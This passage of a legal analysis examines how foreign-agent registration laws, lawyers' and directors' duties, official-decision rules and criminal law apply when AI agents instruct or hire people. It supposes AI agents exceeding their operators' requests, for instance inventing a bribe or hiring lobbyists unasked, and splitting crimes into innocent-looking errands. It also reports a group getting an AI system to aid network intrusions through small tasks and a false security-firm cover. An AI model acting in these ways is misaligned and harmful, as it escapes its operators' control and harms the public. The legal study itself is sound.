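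The answer could change if the developer had trained the model to pursue a political aim, such as recruiting users to oppose export controls whenever the subject came up. The developer would then have made its request in advance, and the people who acted on it might be its foreign agents. A model that merely describes a foreign government's policies too kindly is more like a biased newspaper. Telling the two apart would require evidence about the model's training, which users don't have.

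American companies that distribute a foreign model have more reason to worry about having to register. RM Broadcasting had to register because it agreed to transmit a foreign state-owned company's material. A firm that contracted with a state-owned developer to offer its chatbot to Americans might also have to register if the chatbot promoted that state's policies. In *DOJ Releases New FARA Advisory Opinions Affecting Digital Media Platforms*, Kelner (2023) warned that one of the opinions could affect technology companies that host content for foreign entities, though he found little practical guidance in it.

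The location of the servers matters even less. The definition of a foreign principal depends on where people and organisations are, so a foreign government ministry is still a foreign principal if its AI agent runs in Virginia, and an American association doesn't become one by running its agent in Ireland. FARA applies only to activities within the United States, which include the woman's meeting in Washington. The Justice Department also interprets that phrase broadly. Covington describes an opinion that treated an online platform as within the country because it was "clearly viewable" there.

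The location of an AI system's servers might matter for an American company that the system runs, because a company formed in Delaware is still a foreign principal if its principal place of business is abroad. In disputes over which court may hear a case, the Supreme Court defines that place as the company's "nerve center", where its officers direct and coordinate its activities. A Delaware LLC controlled by software may have no officers. A court could look to where the servers are, but software can move between countries in minutes and run in several at once. If a human can switch the system off, that person's home would be a better test.

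### The separate offence of acting for a foreign government

A second federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The crime carries up to ten years in prison. A foreign company or private citizen cannot be the principal under this law.

The definition in § 951 covers an individual who "agrees to operate" subject to a foreign government's or official's "direction or control", so a request alone is not enough. A federal appeals court held in the 2021 case of the businessman Bijan Rafiekian that someone who merely acts in parallel with a foreign government's interests is not its agent. But § 951 isn't limited to politics, so it can cover almost any errand, including photographing a building. Prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant knew she was acting for a foreign government,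 but not that she knew about the duty to notify.

Section 951 exempts legal commercial transactions, which the regulations define to include the sale of services. The woman could argue that a $200 errand qualifies, but the argument would fail if another law prohibited the work. Registration under FARA counts as notice under § 951, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*.

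A recent case shows how instructions can reach people through someone who isn't formally part of a government. In *United States of America versus Augustus C. Romain, Jr*, Chief Judge Pryor (2026) describes how Aleksandr Ionov directed members of a small political party in Florida. Ionov headed a Russian activist organisation and worked with Russia's Federal Security Service. He asked the members for a petition, articles, a four-city tour and protests outside Meta's offices. He sent $7,000 of a promised $12,000 for the tour, and his colleagues asked for links, a location and the number of people who attended. For one protest he requested "a lot of videos and photos". The jury convicted four defendants of conspiring to break § 951, but acquitted three of them of the separate charge of breaking it. The appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2026.

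An AI agent could use a marketplace to do much of what Ionov did, but it would be much harder to prove what the workers knew. In Ionov's case, investigators found a message in which the party's chairman described the organisation as an "instrument of Russian government". If a worker had dealt only with an account called something like "Event Services", there might be no such message, and the government running the agent would have broken American law through people who had committed no crime.

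### Enforcement since February 2025

FARA prosecutions used to be very rare. *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks* counts seven between 1966 and 2016. They became more common after that, until Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memorandum on 5 February 2025, her first day in office, telling prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and § 951 only for conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". The memorandum also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* notes that civil enforcement was to continue.

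Under that policy, prosecutors would be unlikely to charge a woman who argued for a tariff cut on behalf of a watchmaker. They might take more interest if her client were a foreign government, because she also took notes on the meeting and took a photograph outside the office.

Mayer Brown reports that prosecutors dropped the foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar because of the memorandum, but continued with most of the other existing cases. In 2026 a jury convicted former congressman David Rivera, whom prosecutors had accused of secretly lobbying for a Venezuelan businessman. In the case against Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst charged over work for South Korea, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York argued in its *Memorandum of Law of the United States of America in Opposition* (2025) that FARA is not limited to agents of "malign" governments.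 But the office agreed to defer the prosecution two weeks before jury selection was due to begin in 2026, according to FARA.us.

But in September 2025 President Trump directed federal investigators to use FARA against organisations and people with foreign ties whom they suspected of supporting political violence. On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a public reminder that unregistered foreign agents can face civil and criminal penalties. It mentioned governments that use "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations", a description that would fit a ministry behind a false marketplace account quite well. In November a grand jury indicted a Russian national under § 951 over an alleged scheme to watch and gather information on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, as the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*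 (2026) reports. That case fits the Bondi policy because it resembles espionage.

The regulations proposed in January 2025 are still pending. They would replace the current commercial exemption with a test that weighs several factors to decide whether the work mainly serves a domestic or a foreign interest. This would make it harder for the watchmaker's lobbyist to predict whether the work is exempt. The department kept the proposal when it withdrew dozens of others in September 2025, according to Covington's *DOJ Withdraws Dozens of Regulatory Actions, Keeps FARA NPRM* (2025).

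In August 2026, the Justice Department announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department expects the rule to widen the exemptions that companies and law firms use and to clarify how to label digital media. The department set no target date and appears not to have issued a final rule since. None of the published proposals seems to address instructions from AI systems.

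The department is still willing to read the existing law broadly. It published 12 new advisory opinions in the autumn of 2026 and told half of the requesters that they must register.

### Registers in other countries

Britain, Australia and Canada have passed laws on foreign influence, and the European Commission proposed a directive in December 2023. All of these mainly concern foreign states, whereas FARA also covers ordinary foreign companies and individuals.

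| Scheme | Who can be the directing party | Necessary link |
|---|---|---|
| United States (FARA) | Foreign governments, parties, companies and other organisations, and most people abroad | An order, request, direction or control |
| United Kingdom (political influence tier) | Foreign heads of state, governments, their agencies, and governing parties | An agreement or arrangement under which the foreign power directs the person |
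| Australia | Foreign governments and political organisations, and companies or individuals related to them | An arrangement, service, order, request or direction that both sides expect may lead to the activity |
| Canada | Foreign states and powers, entities they control or substantially own, and people acting for them | An arrangement to act under the principal's direction or in association with it |
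| European Union (proposal) | Governments and public authorities outside the European Economic Area, and entities whose actions are attributable to them | A lobbying service of a kind normally provided for payment |

The Swiss watchmaker's lobbyist would therefore not have to register under any of the other four schemes, unless a state backed the company. The same would be true of someone who worked for a privately owned foreign company run by an AI.

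State ownership would bring such a company within some of these laws but not others. Under Australia's 2018 act, a company is related to a foreign government if, for example, the government holds more than 15% of its shares or can exercise substantial control over it. A ministry that can rewrite the goals of the AI system in charge might have such control. Canada's 2024 act would produce a similar result, because it includes entities that a foreign state controls "in law or in fact". In the UK, a state-owned company is not automatically a foreign power, so one would have to show that the state itself was directing the lobbyist through the company. Under the EU proposal, the result would depend on whether the company's actions were attributable to a state, taking all the circumstances into account.

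Australia's law is the clearest on cases where an AI agent departs from its operator's wishes. Under it, a person acts on behalf of a foreign principal only if both knew or expected, when the order or request was made, that the person might carry out the activity. A foreign ministry that asked its software only for a summary of a bill would not have expected lobbying, so a person the software hired to lobby would not be acting on the ministry's behalf. The British and Canadian laws require an arrangement with the foreign principal. A court might find one in the messages from the ministry's software, but that would be a strained reading if nobody at the ministry had wanted the lobbying.

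Someone who acts on the suggestions of a foreign government's chatbot without pay would probably fall outside the EU proposal, which covers services normally provided for payment. Under the British government's guidance, a request counts as a direction only if the foreign power has some hold over the person, such as a contract, payment, coercion or the promise of a future benefit. A friendly suggestion from a chatbot involves none of these. Canada's law might cover the person if he had undertaken to act "in association with" the foreign state, a phrase even looser than FARA's "request". But an undertaking requires him to have agreed to something, and chatting with the chatbot every evening probably doesn't amount to an agreement.

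Britain also has a stricter tier for states the government has specified, initially Russia and Iran. It covers nearly any activity in the UK that such a state directs, not just political work. Under the ordinary tier, a person who fails to register commits an offence only if she knows she has an arrangement with a foreign power, but under the stricter tier it is enough that she ought reasonably to have known. A worker in London who took an anonymous errand through a marketplace could therefore be guilty if it turned out to come from a Russian ministry and the warning signs were plain, even if she missed them.

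## May lawyers, company directors and public officials follow an AI system's instructions?

Lawyers, company directors and most appointed officials may take advice from an AI system, but they may not let it make decisions that the law assigns to them. Elected politicians, by contrast, can mostly vote as a chatbot suggests, though their voters may remove them for it.

A lobbying or foreign-agent register is useful only if someone can identify the party behind a person, but professional and official duties require people to use their own judgment, whoever instructs them. A lawyer who signs whatever an anonymous account sends her has breached her duties even if nobody ever learns who ran the account. However, most people who might run errands for an AI agent are not lawyers, directors or officials, so these duties don't cover them.

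### What a lawyer must decide for herself

Each American state sets its own rules for lawyers, usually based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Model Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent professional judgment and give candid advice. It doesn't mention who instructs or pays her, so it applies equally when pressure on her judgment comes from software.

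Under Rule 1.2, the client still decides what the representation is meant to achieve, and the lawyer consults the client about how to achieve it. If the trade association uses an AI agent to tell its lawyer that it wants an amendment to the bill, she may draft one. But she has to reach her own view on whether the amendment is constitutional before she advises the association, even if the AI agent tells her that it certainly is.

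The ABA ethics committee's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, covers duties such as competence, confidentiality, communication with clients and the supervision of others, as Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* explains. The committee considered AI as a tool that lawyers use, and concluded that a lawyer may not leave work that needs professional judgment, such as negotiating a client's claim, to the tool alone. It did not deal with an AI agent that hires the lawyer, but its reasoning extends fairly easily to that case, because a lawyer who may not hand her judgment to software she chose can hardly hand it to software that a stranger chose.

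### An anonymous AI agent hires a lawyer

Suppose an account called "Harbor Projects" emails a lawyer in Washington and offers her $5,000 to draft an amendment to a bill and explain it to a legislator's staff. The account answers her questions within seconds at any hour. When she asks who is writing, it replies that it is an AI agent and that its operator prefers to stay anonymous. She receives the $5,000 the next day.

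She first needs to know who her client is. The AI agent is not a legal person, so the client is presumably its operator, whom the agent refuses to name. That makes it hard for her to comply with Rule 1.7, on conflicts of interest, because lawyers check for conflicts by comparing a new client's name with their records. The rule generally bars her from acting against another current client, or taking work that her own interests or duties to others would seriously limit, unless the affected clients give informed consent. Under the official comment to the rule, a lawyer who misses a conflict because she had no reasonable checking procedure is not excused. If Harbor Projects turns out to belong to a competitor of a company she already represents, the agent's refusal will be a poor defence.

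Informed consent may also be hard to obtain. The Model Rules define it as a person's agreement after the lawyer has explained the risks and alternatives. A court might attribute the AI agent's "I agree" to its operator, as it would for an ordinary contract. But consent is informed only if somebody received the explanation, and there may be no human at Harbor Projects who reads the emails.

Since 2023, Model Rule 1.16 has also required a lawyer to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation", before she accepts the work and while she does it. She must refuse or withdraw if the client seeks to use her services for a crime or fraud. Under the official comment, lawyers should look harder when the risk is greater, considering factors such as the client's identity, the ownership of a client that is an entity, and the source of money paid into the lawyer's trust account.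 An anonymous AI agent that pays in advance presents a higher risk on all of these factors.

How much the lawyer has to find out is less clear. The ABA's 2023 proposal used "inquire" rather than "investigate", according to a Colorado Judicial Branch document. Yet Hoeflich (2024), in *ABA Formal Opinion 513*, reads the ethics committee's guidance on the new rule as requiring an investigation, and sometimes a substantial one. The committee considered the duty already implicit in the older rules.

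Many states have not adopted the change. Minnesota had not by July 2025, according to Wernz (2025) in *Quandaries & Quagmires*. In March 2026, the D.C. Bar named Wyoming, Arizona, Oregon, North Dakota, Maryland and Massachusetts, apparently as the jurisdictions that had adopted it. Even without the change, a lawyer may not knowingly help a client commit a crime or fraud. Bloomberg Law reported that an earlier ABA opinion on that prohibition requires the lawyer to ask more questions if the facts show a "high probability" that the client has an illegal purpose. *Investigating the Client*, a TalksOnLaw handout for lawyers, lists undisclosed beneficial owners among the opinion's examples.

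All these duties to inquire concern crime and fraud, and lobbying for someone who values privacy is neither. The lawyer could ask every sensible question and learn nothing alarming, and Rule 1.16 would then allow her to continue. The conflict and consent rules give her a stronger reason to turn Harbor Projects away unless the operator identifies itself to her.

Even if it does, the public may not learn who the operator is. The operator can give its name to the lawyer in confidence, and Rule 1.6 would normally require her to keep it secret. If she presents the amendment at an official hearing, Rule 3.9 requires her to disclose that she is there for a client, but not to name the client. The legislator's staff could still ask her who the client is under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, and she would then have to answer or end the meeting.

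The conduct rules work better against an AI agent that has departed from its operator's wishes. Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to consult her client and keep it informed. If the operator had asked the agent only for a weekly summary of the bill's progress, the lawyer would probably find out the first time she insisted on speaking to a human. The woman with the $200 errand has no professional duty to speak to one.

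A lawyer who becomes uneasy partway through the work can usually withdraw. The Model Rules let her do so for any reason if she can leave "without material adverse effect on the interests of the client", a condition discussed in Formal Opinion 516 (April 2025). Withdrawing a month before the committee considers the amendment would probably not harm Harbor Projects, but withdrawing the night before might. She would also have to refund any fee she had not earned, which could be difficult if the money came from an anonymous cryptocurrency address.

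### When the AI agent pays for someone else's lawyer

An AI agent might also pay a lawyer to represent another person. Suppose it finds a shopkeeper who supports the bill and hires a lawyer to prepare him to testify. The shopkeeper is the client. The AI agent then emails the lawyer to say that the shopkeeper should leave his worries about the bill's cost out of his testimony.

Rule 1.8(f) allows a third party to pay a lawyer only if the client gives informed consent, the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the lawyer protects the client's confidential information. The shopkeeper's lawyer would have to tell him about the arrangement, including that she doesn't know who is paying. She could not report his private doubts to the AI agent without his permission. She may still advise him to leave out the cost, but only if she thinks that serves him.

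The Massachusetts version of Rule 5.4(c), in *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4*, bars a lawyer from letting her professional judgment be directed by "a person who recommends, employs, or pays" her to act for somebody else. The official comment, in the American Bar Association's *Law Firms And Associations*, adds that her obligations to the client stay the same when someone else recommends, employs or pays her.

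The rule applies to a lawyer who takes orders from an AI agent that has an operator, because the operator is paying her through its software. If no person is behind the payment, for example because the operator has dissolved and its AI agent is still spending the money, she could argue with some support from the rule's wording that she may take orders from the agent, since it is not a person.

Even then, the wording of Rule 5.4(c) matters little, because other rules also protect the lawyer's independence. Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment without mentioning a payer. Rule 1.8(f) applies to money from "one other than the client" and doesn't use the word "person". Maryland's official comment, in *Md. R. Att'y 19-305.4*, also refers lawyers to the consent and non-interference conditions in Rule 1.8(f). Under Rule 1.7, the lawyer's own wish to keep a generous customer is a personal interest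 that can create a conflict. A drafter could add a few words about automated systems to Rule 5.4(c), but the case for doing so is weak.

Hiring a lawyer through an online marketplace can also raise a fee-sharing problem, because lawyers generally may not share legal fees with non-lawyers. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 5.4 Professional Independence of a Lawyer* summarises a 2025 opinion about a for-profit referral service that charged clients a fixed fee for minor criminal and traffic cases and passed part of it to the lawyer. A lawyer who accepted clients from the service would break the Illinois rules. An errand site that set the price of legal work and kept a share would probably raise the same problem, whether a person or an AI agent posted the job.

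### When the client is an AI-run company

Under Rule 1.13, a lawyer for an organisation represents the organisation itself, which acts through its "duly authorized constituents". The official comment gives officers, directors, employees and shareholders as examples, and software is none of these. An AI system can still convey a company's instructions if the operating agreement provides that the company acts as the system determines. But a careful lawyer would ask to see that agreement and would want a human who could confirm the instructions.

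The rule works less well when the wrongdoer is an AI system. A lawyer who knows that an officer, employee or "other person associated with the organization" is breaking the law in a way that could seriously harm the company must usually take the matter to a higher authority within it, if necessary the highest. Read literally, this duty doesn't cover wrongdoing by an AI system. A sensible lawyer would report the problem to the company's owner anyway. If the company has no human members, she would have nobody to report it to and would have to refuse to help and probably withdraw.

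A lawyer can also avoid most of these rules by setting up a separate lobbying firm and making clear to customers that they aren't getting a lawyer's protections. The official comment to Rule 5.7 lists legislative lobbying among the services that a lawyer may provide without practising law. The firm can then take work from Harbor Projects on much the same terms as any other consultancy, but the general ban on dishonest conduct still applies to the lawyer.

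### Directors can rely on software but not obey it

In Delaware, a board of directors manages a corporation or oversees its management. The directors must be human, so the practical question is whether a director may simply vote as an AI system recommends.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on the expertise of "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care. The word "person" matters more here than in the lawyers' rules. An AI system isn't a person, so a director who acts directly on its recommendation probably cannot claim the protection for expert advice. If the finance director uses the same system, checks the results and signs a report, the other directors can probably rely on the report.

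Losing this protection does not make the director liable. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors lost the benefit of that rule because they approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, relying mostly on a 20-minute oral presentation. A board that approved a merger because an AI system scored it 94 out of 100, without asking what the score measured, would be in a similar position.

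A board may delegate widely but must keep its power to decide. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder complained that a company had handed control to its chief executive by promising him compensation if the board unreasonably interfered with his management. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the complaint because the directors could still overrule him, even if doing so might cost the company money. By the same reasoning, a board could let an AI system run the company's purchasing as long as the directors could stop it. A binding promise to adopt every recommendation would probably be invalid.

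Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company. Many corporate charters protect them from paying damages for carelessness, but under Delaware law a charter cannot protect a director who consciously ignores her duties. A director who skims the AI system's memo and misses an error will probably pay nothing, but one who sets up automatic approval of every proposal and stops reading may have to pay damages personally.

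These limits protect the company and its shareholders, not the legislator whose staff met the woman in Washington. A founder who wants software to make the decisions can also easily avoid them by choosing a limited liability company. Delaware allows an LLC's operating agreement to remove its managers' fiduciary duties almost entirely, leaving only a basic obligation to carry out the agreement in good faith.

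British law is more explicit. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgment, but a director does not breach this duty by acting in a way that the company's constitution authorises. A founder might try to use this exception by writing deference to an AI system into the constitution, but directors would still owe duties of care and have to promote the company's success. The act also defines a "shadow director" as a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. An AI system can't be a shadow director, but an outsider who controls its goals might be one if the directors routinely do as it recommends, and would then owe duties to the company.

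### Civil servants and ministers

When a statute gives a decision to a particular official, someone else generally can't make it for her. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission could not let state regulators make a decision that Congress had given to it. Outsiders could supply facts and advice, but the commission could not merely rubber-stamp their conclusions.

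An agency could try to distinguish that case because an AI system it runs is a tool rather than an outside body. It would still have to give adequate reasons for its decision. If it refused a permit, an American court reviewing the refusal would probably not accept the system's recommendation as a reason in itself, and the official would need to explain what in the application justified the refusal.

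English courts reached a similar result long before AI. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to reject such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. A minister who treated an AI system's objection in the same way would be hard to defend.

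Australia's tax office sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from interest on a tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office later demanded the interest. In 2018, a majority of the Federal Court's appeal bench ruled against him because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to release him, so there was no decision for him to rely on. On that reasoning, an official who forwards an AI system's output without thinking about it may not have made a legally valid decision. This is hard on people who trust such letters, but Parliament can prevent it by authorising automated decisions, as it has in areas such as social security.

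### Albania's AI minister

Albania has produced the closest thing to a court ruling on whether an AI system can hold public office. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot from the government's online services portal, as a minister that would keep public tenders free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" rather than appointing Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

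On 8 October 2026, a majority of the Constitutional Court's judges rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to strike out the relevant parts of two decrees. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's statement. The judges held that they could not review the wording because it affected only the prime minister and created no general rule. They also found that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between state bodies, and that there was no actual office-holder whose eligibility the court could examine.

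In its full reasons, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a computer program without legal capacity and a tool for processing public procurement data, not a minister in the legal sense (Zëri, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). Two dissenting judges would have struck out the provisions. The decrees remain in force, but the majority stated that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

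Diella therefore keeps its title but has no legal authority. If a procurement officer awarded a contract because Diella had ranked one bid first, the award would presumably still be the officer's decision, and she could not excuse a bad one by saying a minister had ordered it. The court didn't have to decide such a case, and there is little sign that one has arisen. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions. By August 2026 the government still had not fully set out how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Anyone who followed Diella's rankings would depend on the agency that built it. Prosecutors are investigating senior officials there over allegedly rigged tenders, though not over Diella's development.

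### Politicians who ask a chatbot

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, promising to let a customised version of ChatGPT called VIC make the decisions while he carried them out. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that an AI system could not be a candidate because candidates must be qualified voters. Local officials put Miller himself on the ballot, and OpenAI shut the chatbot down for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Miller lost the August primary with about 3% of the vote.

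If Miller had won, he would have been the legal mayor. A court could have cancelled an unlawful or unreasoned decision that he copied from VIC, but it could not have made him keep his promise to obey VIC. American law has no general rule that politicians must think for themselves when making purely political choices, such as whether to support a new swimming pool, and they have always been free to follow a party leader, an opinion poll or a spouse.

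European Union law requires members of the European Parliament to vote individually and personally, and no instructions can bind them. An agreement to vote as an AI system directed would therefore have no legal effect. A member who chose to follow the AI system every time would probably still comply with the law, because she would remain free to vote differently.

Most politicians' use of AI is far more modest than Miller's plan. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion. Critics worried about confidential information and the political leanings of the answers. His spokesman replied that he did not share sensitive material. By his own account, Kristersson was taking advice, which no rule on delegation prevents. But his critics were right that voters can't easily tell how much weight such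 advice carries.

### Should anyone hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began arguing in public about how much authority society should give AI systems. Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think people will hand authority to superintelligent AI systems, and in many cases should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would one day lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them.

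Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for humans to keep control over the future. Neither named Anthropic, which responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern but was more open to letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei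 (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

Amodei's distinction is close to one the law already draws, since an official may automate a task but may not give away her authority. The distinction is hard to apply when a task shades into a decision. Scoring bids for a road contract looks like a task, but if officials always accept the highest score, the scoring system in effect determines who builds the road. The executives' remarks would not help a procurement officer decide how closely to check the scores.

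### Taking money or orders from an unknown source

Officials are also subject to rules about accepting money, which apply even if no legal person made the offer. Suppose an AI agent offers a federal procurement officer $5,000 to choose a particular supplier, although its operator never asked it to, and she accepts. Under the federal bribery statute, 18 U.S.C. § 201, an official commits a crime if she corruptly "demands, seeks, receives, accepts, or agrees to receive" something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The offence doesn't depend on who offered the money, and she faces up to 15 years in prison.

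The statute covers an official who merely seeks a bribe, which she can do without anyone agreeing to pay. That would answer her lawyer if he or she might argue that a bribe is a bargain and that the official had nobody to bargain with. In the FBI's Abscam operation, which became public in 1980, undercover agents offered politicians money on behalf of a fictitious Arab sheikh, and courts convicted a senator and six members of the House of Representatives. Given that precedent, an official can probably also take a bribe from software.

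In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as an official act, holding that arranging a meeting is not enough on its own. If the AI agent paid a legislator's aide only to get the woman in Washington a meeting, the payment might not be a bribe under § 201, but the aide would still have a problem under congressional ethics rules on gifts and outside income.

How other rules for federal officials apply to AI systems depends on their wording. Under 18 U.S.C. § 209, executive-branch employees may not take extra pay for their government work from "any source" other than the government, which easily covers an AI agent. The gift regulations restrict gifts from a "prohibited source", defined as a person with certain dealings with the employee's agency. An AI agent with no person behind it doesn't fit that definition, but the regulations also restrict gifts given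 because of the employee's position. The main conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, depends on the finances of the official and people close to her. If she owns a large stake in an AI developer, she generally may not take part in a decision to buy its products, whether or not its chatbot recommended the purchase.

Under a separate statute, 18 U.S.C. § 219, a member of Congress or federal employee can be imprisoned for up to two years for acting as an agent of a foreign principal when required to register under FARA, or for representing one when required to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. In 2024 a jury convicted Senator Robert Menendez under this law and others over his dealings with Egypt.

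If a foreign ministry's AI agent hired a federal employee for the $200 errand, § 219 could apply, because an ordinary worker would have to register under FARA for the same job. If the Swiss watchmaker hired him and his work fell within FARA's commercial exemption, he would not have to register and so would not break § 219. Section 219 would not apply if the AI system had no foreign operator. An official who did not know that his client was foreign would have a good defence, since a court would probably require proof that he knew the basic facts.

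### People with no such duties

A lobbyist or public affairs consultant who isn't a lawyer needs no licence to give political advice, and no professional body can strike her off. Trade associations publish codes of ethics, but membership is voluntary. She may owe her client a duty of loyalty under agency law, but that duty requires her to follow the client's lawful wishes, not to exercise independent judgment about them.

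Campaign staff are in much the same position. A campaign manager could let an AI agent choose which voters to call, what to tell them and where to send each volunteer, and carry out its plan without reading it. Campaign finance law would require the campaign to report what it paid for the software, but would not require her to exercise her own judgment. The candidate could dismiss her for it, but nobody could stop her from running another campaign the same way.

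## Who is guilty if the AI's instructions add up to a crime?

If a human operator intended the crime, the operator is guilty of it, even if an AI agent chose the worker and the worker didn't know she was helping to commit it. If no human intended it, there may be nobody to convict, at least of a crime that requires intent.

Suppose the AI agent that hired the woman in Washington also offers the legislator $5,000 for his vote. It then asks her to hand him a sealed envelope containing the money, but tells her it contains briefing papers. If he agrees to the offer and keeps the money, he has taken a bribe regardless of who or what offered it, but it is harder to say who gave the bribe.

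### The innocent agent

An innocent agent is someone who carries out a criminal act without knowing the facts that make it criminal. Courts treat the person who arranged the act as the one who committed it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an English case of 1575 in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison and passed part of the apple to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder.

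The American federal version is 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), which punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person "or another" did it directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that ordinary aiding and abetting requires two guilty parties, the offender and the helper, while section 2(b) requires only one because the intermediary can be innocent. The crime must be complete, but a court can combine the causer's acts with the intermediary's to establish the offence.

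If the director of the trade association had told the AI to buy the legislator's vote, the director would be guilty of bribery. The official notes to the statute refer to an "innocent agent or instrumentality", so prosecutors could treat the woman as the agent and the AI as the instrumentality.

An AI agent can also split a plan into errands that each look harmless and give them to different people. A worker who sees only one errand usually knows too little to be guilty, because an accomplice must know the essential facts of the crime. An operator who intended the whole plan can't claim the same ignorance. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used this method on an AI system, getting Anthropic's Claude to help break into computer networks by giving it small tasks and posing as a security firm, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*.

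### When no human intended the crime

If the association had asked only for a weekly summary and the AI agent had come up with the bribe itself, nobody at the association would be guilty under § 2(b). The causer must intend to bring about the act and have whatever intent the underlying crime requires, and nobody there had either. The AI agent can't be the causer because federal criminal statutes apply to "whoever" does something, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that this word covers individuals and organisations. The legislator would still be guilty of taking a bribe, even though legally nobody had given one. If the AI agent had instead organised a fraud with no dishonest recipient, there might be no guilty person.

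Writers call this a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, or a "liability gap", as in *A Criminology of Machines* (2025).

Prosecuting the association itself would probably not help. A company is criminally liable for crimes that its officers, employees and agents commit at least partly for its benefit. The software is none of these, and the woman, who might be an agent, has committed no crime. An AI-run company raises the same problem more clearly. A court can treat the software's messages as the company's offers and acceptances, but it would have to go much further to find that the company had a guilty mind when no human did.

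Australian law may be moving in that direction. Krook describes a 2024 consumer-law case in which High Court judges found a company's state of mind in the systems its senior people had set up. Krook would extend this reasoning to AI developers with poor safety practices. It might also cover an AI-run company whose founder built it to win contracts by any means, but applying it to serious crimes would probably require legislation.

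### Why nobody can conspire with software

Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and prosecutors like the charge because the agreement itself is an offence, even if the crime never happens. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* says there are "no one-man conspiracies", so at least two people must truly agree. An undercover officer who only pretends to agree doesn't count, and the case for counting an AI system, which isn't a person, is even weaker.

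If the woman knew what was in the envelope and agreed to deliver it, she would be guilty of bribery once she handed it over. If the police stopped her an hour earlier, prosecutors could not charge her with conspiring with the AI agent. They would have to prove an attempt, which requires a substantial step towards the crime. She could still be guilty of conspiring with a hidden human operator who used the software to reach an agreement with her, because prosecutors don't have to identify every conspirator. Two workers who knowingly agreed to do the job together would also be conspirators.

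Many states go further than federal law and convict someone of conspiracy if she sincerely agrees with a person who is only pretending to agree. Their statutes generally still refer to an agreement with another person, so a worker would probably have a better defence if she knew she was dealing with software than if she thought it was human.

The rule also protects operators. Under federal law, conspirators are guilty of foreseeable crimes that their partners commit to further the plan. An operator whose only partner is an AI agent has no fellow conspirators, so the operator isn't guilty of the agent's additional crimes on that basis.

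### Krook's twenty combinations

Krook's paper is the most detailed treatment of AI agents that hire people for criminal work, and it mainly concerns English law. It examines whether each of four parties is criminally liable in five scenarios. In the first, someone tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run it. In the second, the operator asks for a crime and gets around the AI system's safeguards. The other three involve an operator nobody can identify, a group of operators with no clear leader, and a network of AI agents that instruct one another. The table gives the paper's conclusions.

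| Scenario | Operator | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
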